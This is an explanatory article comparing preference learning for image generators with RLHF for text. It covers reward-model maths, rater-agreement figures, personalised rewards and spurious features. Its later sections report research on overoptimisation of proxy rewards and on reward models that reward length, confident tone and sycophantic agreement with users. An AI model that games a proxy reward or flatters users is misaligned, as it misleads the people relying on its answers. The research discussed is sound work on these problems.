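# Why preference learning over images behaves differently from preference learning over text

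## What is preference learning, and what changes when the output is an image?

Preference learning trains a generative model on people's choices between outputs. It suits tasks where people can tell a good result from a bad one but can't write a formula for "good", such as giving a helpful answer, writing a readable summary, or making a pleasant picture that fits its description. Researchers developed the method largely on language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is now also standard for image and video generators.

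The equations of preference learning carry over from text to images almost unchanged, but it is much less clear whether the practical lessons do. Image generators differ from language models in their output, and usually also in how they produce it, what kind of model scores it, and who supplied the human preferences. So when preference learning behaves differently on images, the type of output is only one possible cause.

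### From choices to a tuned generator

Preference learning trains on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a worker chats with a model and then rates two candidate replies against each other on an eight-point scale. Training keeps only which reply the worker preferred and discards the rest of the rating. Image companies collect the same kind of data from their customers. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers several pictures for each prompt and uses the customer's selection as a label.

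Research datasets collect preferences in different ways. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app that shows users two images for a prompt they have just written. Users click on the better image or declare a tie, then a new image replaces the loser and they choose again. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images at a time. A ranking of k images contains up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine images yields up to 36. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, had also ranked four to nine text responses at a time.

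A label of this kind is purely relative. Both replies may be wrong, or both pictures ugly, and one of them still wins.

The second stage fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Turning choices into scores requires some assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score r, the formula becomes

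P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, a person is 50% likely to prefer either one. A score gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored output. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

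loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

For the same gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored output and 1.31 if they chose the other one. If the reward model gives both outputs the same score, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the person chose. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, so the model learns to keep its gaps small where people's choices are hard to predict.

The loss depends only on score differences within a pair, so adding the same constant to every score leaves each Lambert formula for the pair unchanged. Both outputs in a pair share a prompt, so that constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, and nothing in the loss ties the score of a good castle to the score of a good cat. The scores also don't distinguish a slight preference that everybody shares from a split between two camps with strong and opposite tastes. If 73% of people prefer A, a gap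 of 1 fits best in both cases.

Some image scorers modify the method slightly. Kirstain and colleagues treat a tie as half a vote for each image. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a bell curve, whose width lets the reward model represent uncertainty about pairs that annotators may have misjudged.

In the third stage, developers tune the generator so that its outputs score well. The usual objective is

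maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output that the generator produces for it, π is the generator during tuning and π₀ is the generator as it stood before. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and the KL divergence measures the drift:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all outputs y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

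It is zero when the two generators produce every output with the same probability, and it grows as the tuned one favours outputs that the original would rarely produce. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. A large β keeps the tuned generator close to the original, while a small one, according to Lambert, gives the optimiser more freedom to increase the reward.

The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the human judgement that developers want to satisfy (the true quality). The reward model was trained on a limited set of outputs, so its scores for anything far outside that set are unreliable. Best-of-N is another way to use a reward model that takes less compute and leaves the generator unchanged. It draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

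*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this same loss and objective for images, with an image in place of the text reply.

### Text, pixels and image tokens

A text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a finite vocabulary. A language model writes it from left to right, assigning a probability to each possible next token. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. A language model can therefore compute how likely it was to write any particular reply. This makes the KL penalty easy to estimate. Developers sample a reply from the tuned model, compute its log-probability under both the tuned and the original model, subtract the original model's value from the tuned model's, and average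 the differences over many replies.

An image is an array of numbers indexed by height, width and colour channel. A 1,024 by 1,024 image with three channels holds about 3.1 million numbers, which have no natural sequence. A person reading a text answer works through it in order and can stop at the sentence that goes wrong, while a person viewing an image sees the whole picture at a glance and may not go back to check details such as the number of fingers on a hand.

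Most recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often working on a compressed version of the picture. Flow-matching models are closely related and also go from noise to image in steps. Xu and colleagues ran their reward model on the intermediate results of a 40-step process. Every image scored low up to about step 15, and the reward model could generally distinguish good images from bad ones only after step 30.

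Such a process doesn't readily give the probability of the finished image, because an enormous number of denoising paths can lead to the same image and its probability combines all of them. It can be estimated, but this takes extra computation. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason that RLHF algorithms for language models, which rely on the likelihood of a whole generation, do not apply directly to diffusion. The KL term in the objective is hard to compute for the same reason, so tuning methods for diffusion models need some substitute for the simple subtraction that works for text.

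Some image generators work like language models, however, so these differences don't come from images as such. These generators use a tokenizer, a network that compresses an image into a short sequence of entries from a fixed codebook and can turn the sequence back into pixels. A transformer then predicts the sequence one entry at a time. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) writes the probability of an image as the same product of conditional probabilities that Vo gives for text. NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, built an image generator from one of its own language models. Its codebook has 196,560 entries, and its tokenizer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At one token per patch, the picture above takes 4,096 tokens instead of 3.1 million numbers. NVIDIA then trained the generator further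 with reinforcement learning.

Some image generators combine features of both families. *SNCE* (2026) describes discrete diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence of image tokens and fill in many at once. *Autoregressive Visual Generation Needs a Prologue* (2026) lists hybrids, including one that drops the codebook and runs a small diffusion process for every token. Still, comparing token-based image generators with diffusion models helps locate the cause of a difference from text, which is more likely to be the medium if the difference appears with both kinds of generator and the generator if it appears only with diffusion models.

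Good data for that test are scarce. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected human choices among images from both kinds of generator, with 73,697 images from CogView2, which is token-based, and about 102,000 from each of three diffusion models. But CogView2 has 24 billion parameters and the two versions of Stable Diffusion in the set have 0.89 billion each, so these generators differ in size as well as type.

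### What does the scoring

For text, the standard reward model is a language model. Developers take a trained language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a score. The reward model therefore starts out with roughly the same command of language as the model it will judge. Alternatively, developers can skip the extra layer and prompt a language model to say which of two replies is better, an approach called "LLM-as-a-judge".

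The first widely used image scorers were built on CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. In each training step, according to *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), CLIP receives a batch of N images and N texts and has to find the N true pairs among the N × N possible ones. It learns to give matching images and texts similar vectors. This similarity then serves as a measure of how well an image fits a caption, although CLIP processes the two separately and combines them only at the end, when it multiplies their vectors. CLIP is not trained to predict which of two images that fit a caption people would prefer.

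BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines image and text earlier than CLIP does. One of its components is a text encoder with added layers that use the image while processing the words, and it is trained partly to classify whether a text matches an image. BLIP also generates new captions for web images and filters out captions, old or new, that do not match. Xu and colleagues trained a preference model on each, using the same preference data, and predicted human choices with 65.1% accuracy using BLIP and 63.0% using CLIP. They attribute the gap partly to BLIP's cleaner training data.

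Four scorers built in this line recur throughout the research on images:

- ImageReward: Xu and colleagues put a small scoring network on top of BLIP and used about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators.
- PickScore: Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 584,000 choices by users of their web app.
- HPSv2: Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on choices by hired annotators, from a dataset of about 798,000.
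- HPSv3: Ma and colleagues moved to a vision-language model and 1.17 million comparisons, partly from annotators and partly from Midjourney users.

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Ma and colleagues chose one because they considered the features of CLIP and BLIP too limited. They say the base model was Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, while Su and colleagues say it was the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

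By 2026, image scorers were built very much like text scorers. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.6-27B, added a single linear layer that reads the state of a final marker token, and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss. They used about 5 million votes that visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing models, had cast on images from more than 100 generators. The judge approach also has an image version. *RubricRM* (2026) presents a model that writes its own criteria for an image before choosing between two candidates. This convergence complicates older comparisons between images and text, because a study that compares PickScore with a text reward model compares CLIP with a language model at least as much as it compares images with text.

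### Where the two media can be compared

Preference learning over images could first differ from preference learning over text in the labels. Inter-rater agreement is how often two people judging the same pair choose the same output, and it limits how well any reward model can predict one person's choice. If people agree less about images than about text, an image reward model's scores rest on weaker evidence.

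The reward model may learn the wrong thing even from good labels. It may learn spurious features, which are properties that raise the score although nobody asked the raters to judge them. In text, the familiar example is length. An image of fixed size cannot get longer, but its colour, contrast, style or detail might raise the score in the same way.

Another difficulty is checking the result. A program can test a mathematical answer or a piece of code, and Ban and colleagues list similar rewards for images, such as using object detectors to check for the requested objects and text recognition to check the lettering on a sign. But there is no such test for whether the light in a landscape is beautiful.

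All of this contributes to overoptimisation, the stage of tuning where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. With language models, researchers can plot that decline against the KL divergence from the original model. They can't measure that divergence directly for a diffusion model, so plotting the same curve for images takes some extra decisions.

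## Do people agree less about images than about text?

Published figures don't clearly show that people agree less about images than about text, even though judging a picture seems more like a matter of taste than judging the answer to a question. Agreement ranges from 62% to 93% for images and from about 70% to 77% for text. Much of that spread comes from which outputs people compared and how researchers counted their answers.

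### What an agreement rate measures

Take a single pair of outputs, A and B, and suppose that a share p of people prefer A. Two people picked at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

When people choose between two options, the chance that two randomly chosen people agree ranges from 50%, if people split evenly, to 100%, if everyone prefers the same option.

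The same share limits a reward model. It gives each output one score, whoever is looking, so the best it can do is to favour the more popular output every time. If that is A, it predicts a random person's choice correctly with probability p. Solving the formula for p turns an agreement rate a into a ceiling on accuracy:

ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 65.3%, for example, gives a ceiling of 77.7%.

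This conversion assumes that all pairs in the dataset are equally hard to judge, which is unlikely. If they are, a dataset with 75% agreement has a ceiling of 85%. But if people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, agreement is still 75%, the average of 100% and 50%, while the ceiling drops to 75% because no model can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs.

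Those two cases are the extremes. The ceiling can't be higher than the formula's value. It also can't be lower than the agreement rate, because the best predictor does at least as well as copying another rater's answers. So 65.3% agreement puts the ceiling between 65% and 78%. A reward model with 65% accuracy on such data might already be at the ceiling, or it might have 12 points left to gain.

When many people judge each pair, the ceiling can be found more directly by counting how often a single rater sides with the majority. That share is the average of p over all pairs, with p always measured for the more popular output, and it equals the best predictor's accuracy against individual raters.

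### Agreement on images

Agreement among ImageReward's annotators was near the bottom of the range. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. On average, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs and two of the researchers on 71.2%. The spreads around these averages were 5.6 and 11.1 points, so the gap is weak evidence that expertise helps. The annotators had studied written criteria, and inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation for the low figures.

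ImageReward reports that a single annotator agreed with the majority on only 53.9% of pairs. This is hard to explain because, by the arithmetic above, people should agree with the majority at least as often as they agree with one another. Tied votes in a small panel might have counted as disagreements. The 53.9% figure can't be the ceiling for reward models, since they score well above it.

Later reward models give a better hint. Ma and colleagues ran eight scorers on ImageReward's test set, including their own, much larger HPSv3. None scored above 67.5%, and ImageReward itself scored 65.1%. This suggests that the ceiling is closer to 65% than to 78%, although most of these scorers learned from other raters and other images, which could also have lowered their scores.

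HPDv2, the dataset behind the HPSv2 scorer, shows how much depends on the images. Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each of 400 groups of images in its test set. A group held nine generators' outputs for one prompt, and in 100 of the groups also a real photograph. Two raters agreed on 78.1% of pairs on average, but the rate depended heavily on which two generators had made the images:

- Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, an older and weaker diffusion model: 93.1%
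- Stable Diffusion 2.0 against a real photograph: 65.8%
- Stable Diffusion 2.0 against Stable Diffusion 1.4: 65.2%
- FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP, two systems from before the current diffusion models: 61.6%

Wu and colleagues plotted these rates against the difference between the two generators' HPSv2 scores and found that agreement was higher when the difference was larger. Agreement was 65.2% for the two Stable Diffusion versions, almost the same as the 65.3% in ImageReward, whose test images all came from Stable Diffusion too. ImageReward's low agreement may therefore be due more to how similar the images were than to the people judging them.

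Wu and colleagues also compared single raters with the group's averaged ranking and found 85.0% agreement. An averaged ranking is close to a majority vote, so this is roughly the ceiling for predicting individual raters on HPDv2, and it lies within the 78% to 87% that the formula allows. On the same test set, HPSv2 reaches 83.3% and HPSv3 reaches 85.4%. These models have almost no room to improve if their scores count matches with individual raters, but a perfect model could still reach 100% if the scores count matches with the averaged ranking.

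Ma and colleagues report higher agreement for HPSv3's data, but they use a different measure. They had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, with a "convergence rate" of 80%. Applicants for the annotation work then had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. The convergence rate can't be the same as agreement between two raters, because Ma and colleagues put it at 59.9% for HPDv2, where Wu and colleagues found 78.1% agreement. So the artists' 80% doesn't show that artists agree more than ordinary raters.

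Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair in the main dataset. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset and say that they trained HPSv3 on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. If confidence means the share of raters on the winning side, the second rule requires a unanimous vote, because even 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. Such a rule removes a great many pairs. If 80% of people prefer one image, nine raters are unanimous only 13% of the time. What remains is mostly pairs that nearly everyone finds easy, and high agreement on them follows from the selection. (Midjourney customers' choices went into the training data without this filter, since only one person had made each choice.)

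### Agreement on text

InstructGPT provides an early benchmark for agreement about text. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared the preferences of trained in-house annotators with those of hired members of the public on 209 prompts, each with two replies from the same language model. Both groups could call a pair a tie. They gave the same answer on 70% of the prompts and opposite answers on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other preferred one of the replies.

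Yan and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, the two groups gave the same answer on 77% of prompts and opposite answers on 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% are presumably prompts where one of the groups still answered "tie". If so, when both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one 92% of the time. The same judgements can yield an agreement rate of 70%, 77% or 92%, depending on how one treats ties.

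Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often raters took opposite sides in two larger text datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used individual ratings that had previously been released only in combined form. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get a preference. Raters took opposite sides on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight.

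The share of pairs with any dissent grows with the number of raters, so it is not an agreement rate. If 88% of people prefer the same reply in every pair, a panel of four will include a dissenter about 39% of the time, as in MultiPref, but a panel of ten will include one 71% of the time. Two raters would agree on about 79% of such pairs. That estimate is optimistic for MultiPref because it counts ties and slight preferences as agreement.

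Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Their version penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones. It is low for both text datasets, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so raters agree only weakly about text.

### Comparing like with like

The table includes only rates at which two raters, or two groups of raters, gave the same answer.

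| Source | Who judged | What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Hired annotators | Stable Diffusion images | 65.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Researchers | Stable Diffusion images | 71.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Hired annotators | Images from two versions of Stable Diffusion | 65.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Hired annotators | Images from nine generators, and photographs | 78.1% |
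| InstructGPT | Training labellers | Replies from language models | 72.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Trained group and public group | Replies from one language model | 70%, or 77% without ties |

Overall, the image and text figures overlap. Among outputs from the same generator or family of generators, agreement is somewhat higher for text (70% to 77%) than for images (65% to 71%). But the prompts that Yan and colleagues used included mathematics, logic and tables, where one reply may be wrong. Agreement might have been lower on a set of poems. None of these studies had the same people judge both media, so the remaining difference could easily come from the prompts or the raters.

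Contradictory prompts can also lower agreement on images. ImageReward used prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of what people typed into Stable Diffusion. Wu and colleagues found that many of these prompts contradict themselves. One, for example, asks for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyper-realism. Two raters may then disagree because each follows a different part of the prompt. For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words, which may explain part of HPDv2's higher agreement.

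Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as brush technique and composition. Each expert scored paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from scores. The experts and paintings were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference. People use a five-point scale differently, and one expert may give a 3 where another would give a 4.

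Offering a tie can also raise agreement. When Kirstain and colleagues were designing the Pick-a-Pic app, they tried showing four images, two images, and two images with a tie button, and the last layout produced the highest agreement. A tie button spares people with no preference from choosing at random. Yan and colleagues found that agreement on text rose after they left ties out, which is compatible with this result because leaving out ties afterwards removes the cases where one side answered "tie" and the other did not.

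Filtering raises agreement for both images and text. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back for their analysis. Comparing HPSv3's filtered image pairs with the complete HelpSteer2 data would overstate how much people agree about images.

High agreement doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, because raters who share a bias, such as a preference for attractive faces, will also agree more often.

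### Taste or error?

If two people disagree about a pair, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have missed a fault or clicked carelessly. This matters for training because errors average out as more people vote, but differences in taste don't. The simplest test is to show the same person the same pair again later. People who give the same answer twice but disagree with each other probably differ in taste, while people who contradict themselves are guessing. The agreement rates above come from different people judging the same pair, so they can't separate differences in taste from errors.

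Pick-a-Pic offers indirect evidence, because its labels come from the people who wrote the prompts. Kirstain et al. asked their own friends and colleagues, whom they call experts, to predict these users' choices. The experts scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for chance and 70.5% for PickScore.

Chance is above 50% here because of how Kirstain and colleagues scored ties. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. Always answering "tie" would therefore earn full marks on real ties and half marks on everything else, for a score of 56.8% if 68 of the 500 test examples were ties. So the experts did only 11 points better than someone could without looking at the images. PickScore's lead over the experts is small given that each score has a sampling error of about two points on a test of this size.

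But some of the experts' misses came from missing information rather than different taste. The users often wrote down only part of what they had in mind, and the experts saw only the prompt. Someone who types "a castle at night" while imagining a ruin may reject a beautiful intact castle, and a stranger with the same taste could not have known. Kirstain and colleagues make this point and conclude that preference data should come from the users rather than from outside annotators. Hired raters all see the same prompt and none of them wrote it, so they can't disagree with each other for this reason, although they may fill the gaps in the prompt differently.

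For text, Zhang and colleagues looked at the reasons directly. They read 100 contested pairs from each dataset, drew up a list of ten causes, and then had three of the team label 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common, apart from disputes about refusals:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
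| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Matters of style are far more common here than errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than noise. Their method can't fully establish this, because if a tired rater picks at random between a long reply and a short one, a reader looking for the cause afterwards will still find a difference in length. The three labellers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas just under 0.6. Still, the list suggests that judgments of text are subjective too, because people disagree about the presentation of a reply much as they might about the style of a picture.

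Personal reward models provide another test of whether disagreement comes from taste or random error. A person's earlier choices can help predict their taste but not their random errors. If a model predicts someone's choices better after learning from that person's history than from everybody's, at least part of the disagreement must be taste.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, did this for 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They first had a vision-language model mark 50,000 images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood. They compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions and trained a scorer to rate any image on each of them. The reward for a particular user is then a weighted sum:

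reward for user u = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

The scores s are the same for all users, and only the weights λ differ between users. Bai and colleagues found the weights by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each user's past choices. For users with few choices, they started from the average user's weights and limited how far the fitted weights could move from them.

The personal weights correctly predicted 77.1% of 50 further choices per user, compared with 69.5% for a single set of weights shared by all users. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in every group, including users with only 11 to 20 training pairs. The personal weights made about a quarter fewer mistakes than the shared weights, which is good evidence that taste accounts for a real share of the disagreement.

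The gain may be too large, because winning images in Pick-a-Pic stay on screen and so often appear in several pairs in a row. Unless the split between training and test data keeps all pairs for a prompt together, the personal weights may have been fitted partly to images that reappear in the test. The 77.1% also isn't comparable to the experts' 68.0%, because Bai and colleagues tested only users with a long history and scored only choices without ties.

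The other 22.9% of choices could be slips, unstated intentions, or tastes that 50 dimensions don't capture. Going from 50 to 100 dimensions didn't improve accuracy, so adding more is unlikely to help much.

People also seem to fall into groups with similar tastes, to some extent. In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to use a person's earlier likes and dislikes to predict whether they would like another image. They added learned vectors, shared by all users, that can represent common interests. One user outside the training data activated these vectors in almost the same pattern as a user in the training data, and both liked silhouettes, night scenes and landscapes with dramatic skies. This is only one example, but if such groups are common, a developer could serve many tastes with a few reward models.

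### What averaging does to a reward model

Most reward models learn one score for everybody, without accounting for these differences. If 60% of people prefer vivid colours and 40% prefer muted ones, a Bradley–Terry model trained on their choices learns a score gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of vivid images, which accurately reflects the split.

Tuning then makes the output nearly uniform, even when the majority preference is modest. The generator that best satisfies the usual objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a vivid image over a muted one by 58. A generator that used to produce both equally often would now produce vivid images 98% of the time. Best-of-N has a similar effect and would pick a vivid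 image 94% of the time when choosing from four. The 40% who like muted colours almost never get them, even though the reward model represented their preference correctly.

Reward models often don't represent disagreement between raters correctly. Developers commonly combine several raters' answers into one majority label before training, so a narrow win looks the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on such labels from HelpSteer2, using the five-point helpfulness scale. The model's scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most raters saw a tie. Where some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the value for agreement than to that for a tie.

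Training on every individual answer instead of the majority made the scores less extreme, but the model still couldn't distinguish contested pairs from settled ones. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each reply, which lets it learn how much opinions vary. HPSv3's bell curves could in principle capture this variation for images, but its developers had already filtered out many of the pairs on which people disagree.

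A forced choice also hides cases where people would have been happy with either output. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether text replies to questions about local values and customs were acceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three people judged three replies and could accept as many as they liked. A majority accepted more than one reply for 79% of the prompts, so picking a single winner would discard other replies they found acceptable.

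The 79% doesn't by itself show that there are several valid points of view, although Chua and colleagues take it as evidence of them. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If each of them had accepted replies at random at that rate, 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved reply. So the figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted replies. It does show that asking which reply people prefer is different from asking which replies they find acceptable, and preference pairs record only the answer to the first question.

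### What personal rewards gain

The alternative to averaging is to let the reward depend on the user. Language models make this easy because a user can write "keep it short" or the developer can add a summary of earlier conversations to the prompt. Bai and colleagues point out that a diffusion model has no comparable way to read a user's history and reason about it. This limitation comes from diffusion models rather than from images themselves, so an image generator built on a language model might not have it.

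Bai and colleagues' method leaves the generator unchanged. It starts from random noise. Then, 30 times, it generates an image, computes the user's personal reward, and adjusts the noise to raise that reward. The resulting images won 63.0% of the time against ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Images made by adding a written profile of the user to the prompt won 55.7% of the time, and images from a generator fine-tuned to take user profiles as an extra input won 58.5%. General-purpose scorers such as PickScore did not consistently give the personalised images higher scores, as one would expect if the method changes whom an image suits rather than how good it is overall.

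However, the users never saw these. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the images instead. It wrote a profile of each user from ten of their recorded choices, then decided which image fitted the profile better. The 63.0% therefore shows that the images match a language model's description of a person's taste, but not necessarily that the person would like them.

In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a user's taste from a handful of images the user had liked or disliked. They tested whether their model's internal representation of a user could identify that user among 300. The identification was correct about 20 times as often as chance, but that was still only about once in 16 attempts.

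Their data may also make taste look simpler than it is. About 50,000 of the users were simulated, each by a language model given a list of about fifty visual attributes to like or dislike. For the smaller set of real users, taken from Pick-a-Pic, Mo and colleagues removed images that conflicted with widely shared preferences. This makes the data cleaner but also removes some of the unusual choices that a personal reward model is supposed to learn.

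## What do reward models reward by mistake?

Reward models for both text and images reward qualities that nobody asked raters to judge. With text, these include a confident tone, agreement with the user, and length, although some recent reward models penalize length instead. With images, attractive faces raise the score, and several reward models push pictures of people towards White subjects or bare skin. Some of these biases start with the raters, while others appear only when a reward model learns from the raters' choices, and more careful raters won't necessarily remove those.

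### How a spurious feature gets in

Reward models often learn to reward a spurious feature because it tends to accompany good work. A thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, so raters choose longer replies more often even if none of them cares about length. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same whether a property caused the choice or was only correlated with it. Length is also much easier to detect than thoroughness, so a reward model can predict many choices from length without learning to recognize a thorough answer.

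Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such imbalances in 2,500 pairs of replies from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one reply in a pair used list formatting, raters chose that reply 65.5% of the time. The same comparison for jargon gave 54.4%.

Tuning can turn a slight imbalance into a large one, as in the earlier example where a 60% preference for vivid colours led to almost uniformly vivid images. If a reward model learned the jargon imbalance exactly, tuning with β = 0.1 would raise the share of replies that use jargon from half to roughly 85%.

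Some training methods for image generators can further amplify a reward model's mistakes. They score a group of images for the same prompt and divide each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives examples in which CLIP and HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, score all images for a prompt almost identically. Dividing by such a small standard deviation turns tiny score differences into large ones, even when they have nothing to do with quality.

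Researchers can test whether a bias belongs to the raters or to the reward model by having both judge the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite replies to contain more of one feature, then rewrite those versions to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, general side effects of rewriting were unlikely to explain a difference between them. Three people and four reward models judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

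The reward models favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs and differed from the human majority in only about 15%, so the raters themselves seem to prefer lists. But for jargon, and for vague replies that make many broad claims, the reward models differed from the majority in more than half of the pairs. Averaged over five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

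These judges were not the people whose choices had trained the reward models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups. In the training data, people had chosen jargon slightly more often than they rejected it.

### Length and confidence in text

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of text reward models. It examines four recent models that rank near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

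One test for length bias used school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer and remain correct. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A sound reward model should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding.

The DeBERTa reward model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length, but it scored padded correct solutions highly. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

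The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. On a broader benchmark, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that had overcorrected. These positive correlations don't necessarily show bias, because the longer replies may have been better.

The test for overconfidence added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the answer. A wrong answer with this hedge is better than a wrong answer stated as fact, but all five reward models scored the unhedged version higher significantly more often. Hedging a correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. Training a generator on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right. Fein and colleagues did not collect judgements of these answers from people,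 so their results don't show whether human raters have the same bias.

### Sycophancy and familiar styles in text

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues selected questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model now scored that answer highest.

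| Reward model | Went with a wrong suggestion | Went with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

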